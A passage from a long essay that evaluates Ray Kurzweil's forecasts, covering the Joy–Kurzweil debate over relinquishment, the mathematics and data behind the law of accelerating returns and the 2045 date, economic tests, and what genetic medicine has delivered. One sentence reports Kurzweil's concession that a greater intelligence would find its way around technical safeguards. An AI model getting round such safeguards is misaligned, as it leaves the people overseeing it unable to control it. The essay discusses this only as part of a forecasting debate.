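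Kurzweil is more cautious about what happens just after 2029. Unlike some writers, he does not expect the first machine with human-level intelligence to improve itself at once and advance rapidly. He argues that a hundred people from a shopping mall all have human-level intelligence but would make little progress if asked to improve it. A hundred scientists and engineers would do better. In his view, a machine that passes the Turing test is more like the shoppers and would need time to master technical skills. This is part of why he puts about sixteen years between strong AI and the Singularity.

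### The American NBIC report

Between Joy's essay and Kurzweil's 2005 book, two officials at the US National Science Foundation promoted a similar list, abbreviated NBIC for nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Mihail Roco, who led the foundation's nanotechnology work, and the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge edited *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), the report of a December 2001 workshop.

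Two of the four match Kurzweil's N and G, and information technology covers most of what he means by R. Cognitive science has no letter in his scheme. He covers the brain at length, but mainly as a source of methods for building strong AI. Roco and Bainbridge also wanted to use cognitive science to improve how people learn, communicate and work in groups.

Roco and Bainbridge thought the fields were converging because scientists could now study and engineer all kinds of matter, living or not, at the scale of nanometres. Kurzweil instead sees information as the common element. This lets him forecast dates for advances in biology and manufacturing by extending trends in computing, which would be harder to justify if the fields shared only a scale of measurement. Roco and Bainbridge made bold forecasts of their own for the next ten to twenty years, including direct links between brains and machines.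 But their main purpose was to set priorities for research, and their forecasts did not lead up to a single transforming event.

### Whether to stop the research

Joy rejected Drexler's proposal for a shield of nanomachines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators, much as an immune system destroys germs. He objected that the shield might attack the living world it was supposed to protect. He expected shields against engineered organisms and robots to come too late or to be as dangerous as the threats themselves. He thought the only realistic choice left was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

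His model was the renunciation of biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before the international ban of 1972. He conceded that commercial technologies would be much harder to police, because inspectors would have to look inside private companies. He also wanted scientists to follow a code like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. But his model is weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

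Kurzweil agreed with Joy that the dangers were real and often defended him against people who thought them impossible, but he objected to Joy's remedy. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he called giving up technological progress "economic suicide". He also argued that banning a whole field would deny treatment to the sick and drive the research underground, where the least responsible people would control it. He thought nanotechnology would be especially hard to ban because it results from many separate projects to make things smaller.

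Others attacked relinquishment for different reasons. Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, pointed out in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, wrote in MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) that it was arrogant to suppose human logic can anticipate what a technology will do. His objection also counts against Kurzweil, because if nobody can foresee the harm, we can't be confident that the defences will keep up with it.

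Kurzweil proposed heavy spending on defences and "fine-grained relinquishment", which means giving up only the specific things that are too dangerous instead of imposing broad bans. He cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can work, because he said the damage they did was less than a thousandth of the benefit of the networks they infected. He admitted that most viruses could not kill anyone, but argued that people would respond far more seriously to a threat that could.

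Joy and Kurzweil agreed more than their public debate suggested. By 2005 Joy had told Kurzweil that he had never meant to ban whole fields. Both accepted a ban on nanomachines that could copy themselves in the wild, though Kurzweil wanted exceptions. They still disagreed, mostly about whether anyone can separate the dangerous part of a technology from the rest, and the answer differs between genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

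Separation is possible in genetics but hard to enforce. In October 2005 researchers published the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. Kurzweil and Joy wrote in the New York Times that publishing it was extremely foolish and that only approved scientists should have had access to the genome, which was the kind of narrow restriction Kurzweil recommended. But the researchers thought open publication would help others prepare for a pandemic, and once the sequence was online nobody could withdraw it.

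Defence has a better record in this field. In 2020 the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine reached the public less than eleven months after scientists released the virus's genome, much faster than any earlier vaccine. This supports Kurzweil's view that the same science can create both threats and protection against them. Yet the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. A virus that spread as easily and killed a larger share of its victims could do far more harm before a vaccine was ready.

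In theory, Kurzweil's proposal suits nanotechnology best. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that a molecular factory would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves. If they are right, engineers could give up those dangerous machines and still make the products. Kurzweil also endorsed a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle in which a machine has to fetch its copying instructions from a secure central computer, so its owners can stop it from copying itself. Nobody has tested either safeguard, because nobody has built such machines. In 2005 Kurzweil weakened his proposed ban by making an exception for defensive nanobots, which he expected would eventually have to copy themselves in the wild. These would carry the same risk that Joy had seen in Drexler's shield.

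Strong AI is the hardest case because the ability that makes it useful also makes it dangerous. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Kurzweil had accepted in 2005 that well-defined temporary moratoriums might sometimes be necessary, but he did not sign the letter. He called its criterion too vague to be practical and warned that those who paused could fall behind those who did not. No leading developer announced a pause in response.

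Kurzweil conceded in 2005 that his technical safeguards would fail against strong AI, since a greater intelligence would find a way around them. His main strategy, which he admitted was vague, was to encourage liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society, hoping that machines made by that society would share those values.

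## The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases most of his predicted dates on the law of accelerating returns, a claim about growth. He introduced it in his 1999 book and explained the reasoning in a 2001 essay of the same name. He argues that an evolutionary process keeps getting faster because it uses the methods it has already produced to create the next ones. He considers technology an evolutionary process that continues biological evolution.

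Kurzweil also argues that as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on developing it, which raises its growth rate. In his account, any one method, which he calls a paradigm, eventually runs out of potential, and engineers then switch to another that lets growth continue.

Kurzweil quantified the law in 2005 by estimating that the power of information technologies, including their price-performance, was doubling about every year, and that the overall rate of innovation, which he calls the paradigm-shift rate, was doubling every decade. Anyone can check the first estimate against prices and specifications, but the second is much harder to test because there is no agreed way to count innovations of equal size.

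### The derivation

Kurzweil's model has two main quantities. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, so V = aW, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, so dW/dt = bV. (The expression dW/dt means the rate at which W changes, and a and b are constants.) Together these give

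dW/dt = abW.

The more knowledge there is, the faster it grows, and the growth is exponential. Computing power grows with it.

He then adds spending. If the money people spend on computation grows exponentially at a rate g, the equation becomes

dW/dt = ab × e^(gt) × W.

The growth rate, which was constant before, now rises exponentially too, and Kurzweil calls this "double exponential" growth. The solution he printed in 2001 is wrong because it reduces to a formula with the square of time in the exponent, which would make the growth rate rise only linearly. The mistake does not affect his dates, which match a separate formula, a true double exponential that he fitted to data on real machines.

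The assumption that V is proportional to W matters much more. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to the 2005 book, Kurzweil calls it conservative because independent innovations, such as a better circuit and a better chip design, multiply one another's effects. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed instead that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, so V = e^W. Computing power then follows an ordinary Moore's law if people add to knowledge at a steady pace, but becomes infinite in a finite time if computers add to it at a rate proportional to their speed.

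### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Moravec's second case is an example of hyperbolic growth, which has a very similar equation to exponential growth:

| | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | dx/dt = kx | dx/dt = kx² |
| Solution | x = x₀e^(kt) | x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t) |
| Doubling time | Constant | Halves with each doubling |
| Reaches infinity | Never | At t = 1/(kx₀) |

Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and initially grow by 2 per cent a year. The exponential one doubles about every 35 years and reaches only 2.7 after 50 years. The hyperbolic one doubles in 25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25, and the formula reaches infinity in year 50.

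The best-known hyperbolic forecast concerns population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist, and two colleagues fitted a curve to estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years. They found that

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The formula reaches infinity late in 2026, and they gave the date as Friday, 13 November. They reasoned that a larger population is better at solving the problems that limit its growth. The fit was good for the past, but population growth began to slow within a decade or so. For 2020 the formula gives about 27 billion people, when there were fewer than 8 billion. The date has now passed with about 8.3 billion people alive.

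A hyperbolic formula that describes anything physical must fail before the date when it reaches infinity. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* argues that even if the whole Earth turned into solid uranium-235, the explosion would follow a simple exponential.

Kurzweil bases his 2045 date on exponential growth with a shortening doubling time, not on a hyperbola. Popular accounts such as *Machines of Loving Grace* nevertheless explain the Singularity as the point where a mathematical function breaks down.

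The choice between the two formulas depends on how much existing knowledge helps to produce more. If dW/dt is proportional to W², growth is hyperbolic, and if it is proportional to W, growth is exponential. But if each discovery makes the next one harder, dW/dt might be proportional only to the square root of W, and knowledge would then grow roughly as the square of time. The model produces Kurzweil's curve only because it assumes that the feedback is strong enough.

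### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil often says that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He gets this from the paradigm-shift rate. Suppose that the rate doubles every decade, and count each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade is then worth 10 × 2 = 20 years, the second 10 × 4 = 40, and the tenth 10 × 1,024 = 10,240. The total is

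10 × 2,046 = 20,460 years.

This figure is too high because the rate reaches its closing value only at the end of each decade. Treating the growth as continuous gives (10/ln 2) × 1,023, or about 14,760 years.

Kurzweil seems to have used the same shortcut for another figure. In the 2001 essay he recalls a Nobel laureate who said that self-copying nanomachines would not appear for a hundred years. Kurzweil replied that a century of progress at the current rate would take only 25 calendar years. Counting by closing rates gives exactly 25, while the continuous method gives about 30. The 25 years have now passed, and nobody has built such a machine.

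In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the next 20 years' worth of progress would take 14 years, and the 20 after that only seven. The historian Michael Bess extends these steps in *Appendix L* to argue that the reasoning becomes absurd. It would if growth were hyperbolic, with each step taking half as long as the last, because all the steps would then be over in 28 years. If the rate of progress instead doubles every decade, the steps shrink more slowly, from about 12.5 years to 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4, and never converge on a final date.

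The century's total depends, whichever way one counts, on the assumption that the rate of innovation doubles every decade. If the rate doubled every twenty years instead, the total would be about 900 years of progress.

### How the computing curve gives 2045

Kurzweil reached the 2045 date by extrapolating the growth of computing power, a method Moravec had already used. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec plotted how much computing a fixed sum had bought since about 1900, extending Moore's law back to mechanical calculators. He estimated the power of a human brain at about 10 trillion (10¹³) calculations per second and, by projecting the trend forward, expected a personal computer to match it around 2030.

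In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second for each connection. By the time of *Reinventing humanity* he was using 10¹⁶ for one brain and 10²⁶ for all human brains together. His 2001 estimate is 2,000 times Moravec's, but that is only 11 doublings, which is why he says that even a large error about the brain would shift his dates by relatively few years.

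On his 2001 curve, $1,000 buys the capacity of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049. In the 2005 book he moved the second date to the mid-2040s. He assumed that people would then be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computation, a billion times $1,000, so the machines built in that year would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil said in an interview that he chose 2045 because intelligence on that scale would bring a profound and disruptive change.

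The date therefore marks where a smooth curve crosses a level Kurzweil picked. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, thinks the billionfold figure might make sense as an upper limit, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened. But it sees no reason why the events Kurzweil predicts for the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough. His 2024 book keeps the date, although its publisher describes the Singularity as a millionfold gain in people's own intelligence, a different quantity that the old calculation does not produce.

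### The latest price-performance data

Ray Kurzweil says that an inflation-adjusted dollar now buys 75 quadrillion times as much computation as it did in 1939, in remarks collected on the website LifeArchitect under the title *Ray Kurzweil*. That is about 56 doublings, or one every 18 months. The economist William Nordhaus compiled his own data on computing since the nineteenth century and also found enormous growth, but with a sharp break around the Second World War, where Kurzweil draws a smooth curve.

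The 2045 date also requires the doubling time to keep shrinking. Kurzweil's own figures show that it did so during the twentieth century and then grew longer:

| Period | Doubling time of price-performance |
|---|---|
| 1910–1950 | 3 years |
| 1950–1966 | 2 years |
| About 2001 | 1 year |
| 2005–2023 | 16 months |

Kurzweil's 2001 formula implies a doubling time of about 11 months by 2023, and a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. In his 2024 book, he reported a gain of 11,200 times, about a twentieth of that. David Honigmann, reviewing the book for the Spectator, gives a smaller increase, from about 12 million computations per second per dollar in 2005 to about 48 billion, which is a factor of 4,000, or one doubling every 18 or 19 months.

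At 12 million calculations per second per dollar, $1,000 bought about 10¹⁰ calculations per second in 2005. For $1,000 to buy 10²⁶, the capacity of all human brains, by 2045, price-performance would have to double every nine months on average. On Kurzweil's higher estimate of the gain, it has doubled every sixteen months. At that pace, $1,000 will not buy this much computing capacity until about 2075.

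In 2001 Kurzweil assumed that neural network calculations would cost a hundredth as much as ordinary ones. Cutting that cost by another factor of 100 would bring the date forward by about nine years, as would spending 100 times as much. He also says that software improvements multiply the gains from hardware. These improvements could make up the whole difference, but there is no long record of software progress comparable to the hardware chart, so including them makes the forecast less certain.

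Spending already explains much of the recent growth in AI. Honigmann cites the research group Epoch AI for an improvement of just over four times a year, which matches Epoch's estimate for growth in the computation used to train leading models. A sixteen-month doubling time gives only about 1.7 times a year. Most of the rest comes from developers buying more chips and running them for longer. They cannot keep increasing both at the same rate unless their revenue grows to match.

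### S-curves and the missing knee

Growth that looks exponential often turns out to be the first part of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Rabbits in a new habitat, for example, multiply until they run short of food. Theodore Modis, a physicist who has spent much of his career studying S-curves, argued in 2006 that technology would follow the same pattern. Exponential curves and S-curves are almost identical at first, so a good exponential fit to past data cannot show which one a technology is on.

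Kurzweil accepts that each paradigm follows an S-curve, but he expects successive paradigms, like the five kinds of computer hardware on his chart, to sustain exponential growth. He also thinks physical limits are very distant, citing the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that a kilogram of matter could perform up to about 10⁵⁰ calculations per second.

The first part of his reply has some support. In 2001 he predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would then take over, and by 2005 he thought carbon nanotubes were the best candidate for building them. Shrinking transistors did become slower and more expensive. Chipmakers stayed with silicon, but they raised price-performance by designing chips for graphics and AI, using less precise arithmetic and stacking memory in layers. Price-performance kept growing, though more slowly than he had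 forecast.

The distance to physical limits is weaker evidence that a trend will continue, because cost can stop it much earlier. Engineers know how to build faster airliners, but airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s because few passengers would pay for the extra fuel.

Modis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter also objected to Kurzweil's claim that technology is reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth turns explosive. An exponential curve has no knee. Its apparent bend depends on the scale of the graph and falls a few doublings before the right-hand edge, so someone who drew the same curve in 1950 would have seen a knee in the 1940s.

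Kurzweil defines the knee as the stage at which a trend "becomes noticeable", which partly answers the objection. He compares it to lily pads that double every few days. They cover less than 1 per cent of a lake when its owner leaves on holiday, and all of it when he returns a few weeks later. Because the lake has a fixed size, the last seven doublings differ from the earlier ones for the owner. A similar claim about computing needs a fixed threshold too, and Kurzweil uses the capacity of the human brain. The argument then depends on whether that is the right threshold, which cannot be determined from the shape of the curve.

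### The milestone charts

Kurzweil also supports the law with charts that run from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how much time passed before the next one. The gap shrinks from two billion years between the first life and complex cells to 14 years between the personal computer and the Web. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie close to a straight line.

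The biologist P. Z. Myers objected in 2009 that Kurzweil had chosen the events to fit. People know recent history in more detail, so they tend to list recent events separately and group distant ones together. The chart has one point for the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals appeared, but separate points for the telephone, the computer and the personal computer.

Kurzweil had answered a similar objection in the 2005 book. He combined fifteen lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same line. Before he became a critic, Modis had grouped many of the same events into 28 milestones, with a similar result. These results show that Kurzweil did not create the pattern by picking events himself, but the bias remains because everyone who compiled a list was looking back from the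 present and knew more about recent events.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, also objected in 2006 that the chart measures time backwards from the present, so the events crowd together at whatever date its author calls the present. A chart drawn a century earlier would have shown the same acceleration towards its own time. Kelly concluded that the Singularity would always seem near.

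The straight line also implies hyperbolic growth, in which the rate of events goes to infinity at a finite date. If the gap between events is always a fixed fraction of the time left before that date, infinitely many events have to fit in before it. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-term history, found that the milestones closely fit a hyperbola that reaches infinity in about 2029. He expects progress to slow around that time, as population growth did before von Foerster's date. So even if the milestones are sound, they do not support either Kurzweil's claim that the rate doubles every decade or his 2045 date for the transition.

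### The complexity brake and falling research productivity

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that scientific progress slows because the more researchers learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. They called this the "complexity brake". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. They thought the software would require understanding the brain in detail, duplicating one, or building an equivalent from scratch, and that none of these was likely by 2045.

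Kurzweil replied that the brain is less complex than it looks, because the genome that guides its growth contains little information and the brain repeats the same patterns many times. Allen and Greaves had also complained that his law is not a physical law. He answered that the laws of thermodynamics also describe the predictable overall result of many unpredictable events. The comparison is weak, because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its molecules and test it repeatedly, while Kurzweil has only one history of technology to work with.

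Developers have since made rapid progress in AI by training large neural networks, without first understanding the brain in detail. This weakens Allen and Greaves's forecast about AI, but the complexity brake could still slow other sciences. The cost of developing a new drug, for instance, rose for decades while computing became cheaper.

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, tried to measure the overall trend in 2005. He counted about 7,200 innovations from a history of science and technology and divided them by world population. The rate peaked in 1873 and then declined. Kurzweil dismissed the list as arbitrary, although the main evidence for his own paradigm-shift rate is also a list of milestones. His objection had some merit, because historians may need decades to recognise which recent inventions matter, and dividing by population measures something other than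 total progress.

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb avoided this problem in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They compared the growth of measurable quantities, such as crop yields and the number of transistors on a chip, with the number of researchers working on them. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the end of their data each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

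Their result is a serious problem for the derivation. In Kurzweil's equation, more resources make growth faster, so an 18-fold increase in researchers should have shortened the doubling time dramatically. Instead, the chip industry needed that increase just to keep the doubling time constant. The comparison is loose, because Kurzweil's model counts spending on computation and Bloom's team counted researchers, but both equations describe how a larger research effort affects an industry's progress.

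AI might change this by doing the research itself, which is close to I. J. Good's idea of machines that design better machines. The evidence in late 2026 was mixed. The economics writer Noah Smith reviews it in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated but that each further gain cost more than the last. METR, which tests AI systems, guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of a recent acceleration at the developer Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check the figure because METR relied on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own measure of progress.

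### Economic tests

Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) looks in economic statistics for signs that cheaper computing is about to transform the economy. Rapid progress in computing can speed up the whole economy only if computing can replace other things. Consumers would have to shift their spending towards information goods, or businesses would have to substitute machines for workers so readily that labour no longer limited production. Otherwise, computing becomes so cheap that it makes up a tiny share of the economy, and the sectors with slower progress dominate.

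Nordhaus tested these conditions mainly on American data and found that most of them were not met. Some trends were moving toward meeting them, such as the rising share of income that went to owners of capital, but so slowly that any threshold was many decades away. Half a century of exponential growth in computing had not accelerated the economy, though his data ended before the current wave of AI and cannot show what it will do.

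Quiggin had made a similar argument in *Singularity draft review*, the 2005 blog post where he first published his review of Kurzweil's book. He wrote that technological change outside computing and communications had "slowed to a crawl". He noted that the book had taken six weeks to reach him in Australia by sea, as it would have in his great-grandfather's time, although he could download shelves of other books in minutes.

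Quiggin expressed the uncertainty through the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. If the elasticity is 1, halving the price doubles the amount people buy, and total spending stays the same. If it is 1.2, spending rises by about 15 per cent with each halving, and after twenty halvings it is 16 times as high. If it is 0.8, spending falls to a sixteenth after twenty halvings. A small difference in elasticity therefore determines whether computing takes over the economy or becomes almost free and stops adding to growth. Quiggin called this a "knife-edge", because steady growth of about 3 per cent a year requires a value very close to 1.

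He thought in 2005 that the true value was slightly above 1. As an example of what a higher value could do, he pointed to communications, where productivity growth had jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to about 70 per cent once messages became digital. But in problems like weather forecasting, he noted, each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the computation, so exponential growth in computing produces only linear progress. He was unconvinced that the Singularity was near but did not rule out a great acceleration, and he thought even a small chance of one was worth planning for.

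When Quiggin reposted the review in 2012 as *Singularity review repost*, he saw little need to change it. He published it again in October 2026, remarking that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. A month later, in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) applied the argument to the price of AI tokens, the small pieces of text by which developers charge for their models. Tokens were getting much cheaper and people were using more of them, but he doubted that use would grow fast enough to pay for the new data centres. If it didn't, AI might transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave many others largely unchanged, and investors would lose most of their money. He found this outcome slightly more plausible than an AI takeover of the economy, but wrote that "no one can tell for sure".

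## Genetics: what was forecast and what medicine has done

Kurzweil's forecasts for medicine rest on his view that biology has become an information technology. In his 2006 Scientific American article, he described genes as 23,000 small programs that have hardly changed in thousands of years. He expected that researchers' ability to read, simulate and rewrite these programs would grow a thousandfold in less than ten years and a billionfold in 25.

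In 2004 and 2005 he named the methods he expected to matter most:

- RNA interference would switch off genes that viruses, cancers and other diseases depend on.
- Gene therapy would let adults change their own genes, producing what he called "designer baby boomers".
- Cell therapies, including therapeutic cloning, would grow young replacement tissue from a patient's own cells, which doctors could introduce without surgery.
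- Drugs designed for exact molecular tasks would replace drugs that researchers had found by trial and error.

Kurzweil expected the genetics revolution to peak in the 2010s. He and Grossman put the date for stopping and reversing ageing at about 2024. They cited de Grey's forecast that researchers would rejuvenate mice by about 2014 and have human treatments five to ten years later.

### The cost of a genome and the cost of a drug

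Kurzweil's best evidence is the falling price of reading DNA. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracks what its sequencing centres spend, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* calls the resulting graph "iconic". DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the figures, gives about $95 million for a human genome in September 2001 and about $500 in 2022. The cost fell by a factor of about 190,000, halving every 14 months on average. At the pace of Moore's law, it would have fallen by a factor of only about 1,300.

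This is close to the yearly halving that Kurzweil described in 2006, although the fall was not smooth. NHGRI dates the sharpest break to January 2008, when its centres began switching to a new generation of machines. That switch fits his idea that one method takes over from another. But his example of HIV, which he wrote took 15 years to sequence, was wrong. Two laboratories had published its genome by January 1985, less than two years after the virus was discovered.

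New drugs became more expensive to develop even as information became cheaper, which suggests that cheaper information does not make medicine advance at the same rate. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues named this rise in cost "Eroom's law", after "Moore" spelled backwards. Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* estimates that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

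The decline stopped around 2010, and annual approvals have since roughly doubled. Scannell considers this improvement modest compared with the earlier fall, and notes that the newer drugs suit fewer patients on average. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* reports that the largest drug companies' average cost of bringing a drug from discovery to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. US consumer prices rose by about half over those years, so the real increase was also about half.

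| Measure | Period | Change | Average pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of sequencing a human genome | 2001–2022 | Fell about 190,000 times | Halved every 14 months |
| New US drugs per billion dollars of research | 1950–2010 | Fell about 100 times | Halved every 9 years |
| Cost per new drug at large companies, not adjusted for inflation | 2010–2025 | Rose 2.2 times | Doubled every 13 years |

Most of the benefit of sequencing may still be to come, as Kurzweil could argue, because it became cheap only after 2008 and drugs take more than a decade to develop. But chemists had also been getting faster at making and testing molecules since the 1950s, and the cost per drug rose throughout that time.

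### Why cheaper data has not made drugs cheaper

The first of Scannell's two main reasons is competition from old drugs. When a good drug's patent expires, the drug becomes cheap but works as well as before, so a new drug for the same disease has to be better to make money. Companies therefore move to diseases that earlier researchers failed to treat, such as advanced Alzheimer's disease.

The other concerns the models (animals, cell cultures and computer simulations) that researchers use to choose which drugs to test in people. A model has high "predictive validity" if it ranks candidates in the same order as tests in patients would. In 2016 Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated that raising the correlation between a model and human results by 0.1 could help more than testing ten times as many candidates. Computing has mostly increased the number of candidates. The best models have already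 led to good drugs, so the diseases that still lack them are largely those with poor models.

Biology has also proved harder to predict than the genome's modest size might suggest. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* points out that geneticists keep finding deeper complexity, which has held back medical uses. A gene's effect depends on which other genes are active, in which cells and at what age.

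In 2005 and again in 2006, Kurzweil praised torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug that raises HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by blocking an enzyme. He expected precisely targeted drugs like this to replace trial and error. Pfizer tested it in about 15,000 people at high risk of heart disease and stopped the trial in December 2006, five months after his 2006 article. The drug had raised HDL by 72 per cent, as intended, but 93 people who took it died, against 59 in the comparison group.

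He also praised a synthetic form of HDL called apo A-I Milano, because it had shrunk arterial plaque by 4.2 per cent in five weeks in a trial of 47 people. A newer version did no better than a placebo in a later trial of about 120 people, and its developer stopped developing it.

About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, and companies have to recover the cost of the failures from the drugs that succeed. Trials also take time that computers cannot easily shorten. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and prepare for human trials, and seven years to test in people. Making the first stage ten times faster cuts the total from 11 years to 7.4, only a third less. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in two days, but testing and manufacturing took eleven months, even in an emergency with almost unlimited money.

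Deloitte reports that clinical trials have been getting harder, as companies now measure more complicated outcomes and look for patients with rarer conditions. The last and largest stage of testing took 12 per cent longer in 2024.

### Gene silencing and gene editing

RNA interference has become a branch of medicine, though a narrower one than Kurzweil expected. A cell copies a gene into messenger RNA before it makes the protein, and a short piece of matching RNA can make the cell destroy that copy. The difficulty was getting the fragile RNA into the right cells. Researchers solved this first for the liver, which readily takes up tiny fat particles carrying the RNA from the blood.

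In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such drug, patisiran, for an inherited disease in which a faulty liver protein damages the nerves. Its main trial randomly assigned 225 patients to the drug or a placebo for 18 months. On a 304-point scale of nerve damage, patients who took the drug improved by an average of 6 points, while those on the placebo worsened by 28. A successor, vutrisiran, cut the risk of death by about a third over three and a half years in a trial of 655 people whose hearts the same protein had damaged.

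Every RNA-interference drug that the FDA had approved by the end of 2025 acts on genes in the liver, and none treats cancer or a viral infection, two of the uses Kurzweil had stressed. In 2006 he also hoped to silence a gene that makes fat cells store energy, because mice lacking the gene in their fat tissue stayed thin and lived almost 20 per cent longer. The drugs that later transformed obesity treatment instead imitate a gut hormone called GLP-1. Deloitte's *Weight loss drugs boom drives pharma R&D returns* estimates that obesity drugs accounted for a quarter of expected sales from large companies' late-stage research in 2025, up from 1 per cent in 2022.

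Kurzweil correctly identified the main obstacle to gene therapy, which was that doctors could not control where new DNA landed in the genome. CRISPR, a tool that researchers adapted from bacteria in 2012, largely solved the problem by cutting DNA at a chosen place. In late 2023, British and American regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, Casgevy, for sickle-cell disease, in which abnormal haemoglobin distorts red blood cells and causes attacks of severe pain.

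Doctors take stem cells from the patient's blood and edit them to make the form of haemoglobin that people normally stop producing after infancy. They then destroy the remaining bone marrow with chemotherapy and return the edited cells. In the main trial, 29 of the 30 patients followed for long enough went at least a year without a severe pain attack. The trial had no comparison group, but all 30 had been having at least two such attacks a year, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result. The treatment costs $2.2 million in the United States and requires weeks in hospital.

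Doctors in Philadelphia went further in 2025, when they edited a baby's genes inside his body. KJ Muldoon was born with a severe deficiency of CPS1, an enzyme that helps the liver remove ammonia. About half of babies with this condition die in early infancy. His doctors designed a treatment for his particular mutation using a base editor, which changes one DNA letter without cutting both strands. They had it ready within six months and gave him the first dose when he was about seven months old. Seven weeks later he could eat more protein and needed only half as much of his medicine.

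This is the closest medicine has come to Kurzweil's picture of doctors rewriting a faulty program, but it is a single case. The doctors did not measure how many liver cells they had corrected, because taking a sample would have been too risky for him. In November 2025 two senior FDA officials proposed that a few successes of this kind could be enough to approve a method, even if each patient received a different edit.

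Regulators can accept so little evidence because everyone knows what happens to these babies without treatment. A drug for healthy 50-year-olds would need much more evidence, since most of them would stay well for years without it and even a rare side effect could outweigh the benefit. The successes so far are also mostly in diseases with one faulty gene. Scannell says this partly explains the rise in approvals since 2010, because when a single gene causes a disease, researchers can find the right patients and build a model that predicts how they will respond. Modern genetics has helped much less with common diseases, in which many genes each have a small effect.

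### Replacement cells

In 2005 Kurzweil expected doctors to make young tissue either by therapeutic cloning, which creates an embryo from a patient's DNA, or by converting skin cells directly into other kinds of cells. He preferred conversion because it avoided the dispute over embryos. His choice soon proved a good one. In 2006 the biologists Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi added four genes to mouse skin cells and turned them into cells much like those of an early embryo. A year later they did the same with human cells. Researchers can grow these cells into almost any tissue, so few still pursue therapeutic cloning.

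Treatments have come slowly. Kurzweil predicted that people with type 1 diabetes would receive insulin-producing cells with their own DNA, and so would not need drugs to prevent rejection. In 2025 researchers reported on 12 patients who had received a full dose of zimislecel, a treatment made from stem cells. A year after treatment, 10 of them no longer needed insulin. But the cells came from a donor, so all the patients had to take drugs that suppress the immune system.

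In 2024, doctors in Tianjin described a case that was closer to his prediction. A 25-year-old woman stopped needing insulin 75 days after receiving a transplant of cells made from her own fat tissue. She was already taking anti-rejection drugs for an earlier liver transplant, so it is unclear whether she would have needed them for the new cells. Kurzweil had recognised in 2005 that patients would also need protection from their own immune systems, which cause type 1 diabetes by attacking insulin-producing cells.

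He also predicted that someone would clone a human being "soon", but nobody has produced credible evidence of a human clone. His forecast for designer babies was better. He expected the technology in ten to twenty years, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins. A Chinese court later sent He Jiankui to prison.

### AI-designed drugs and simulated trials

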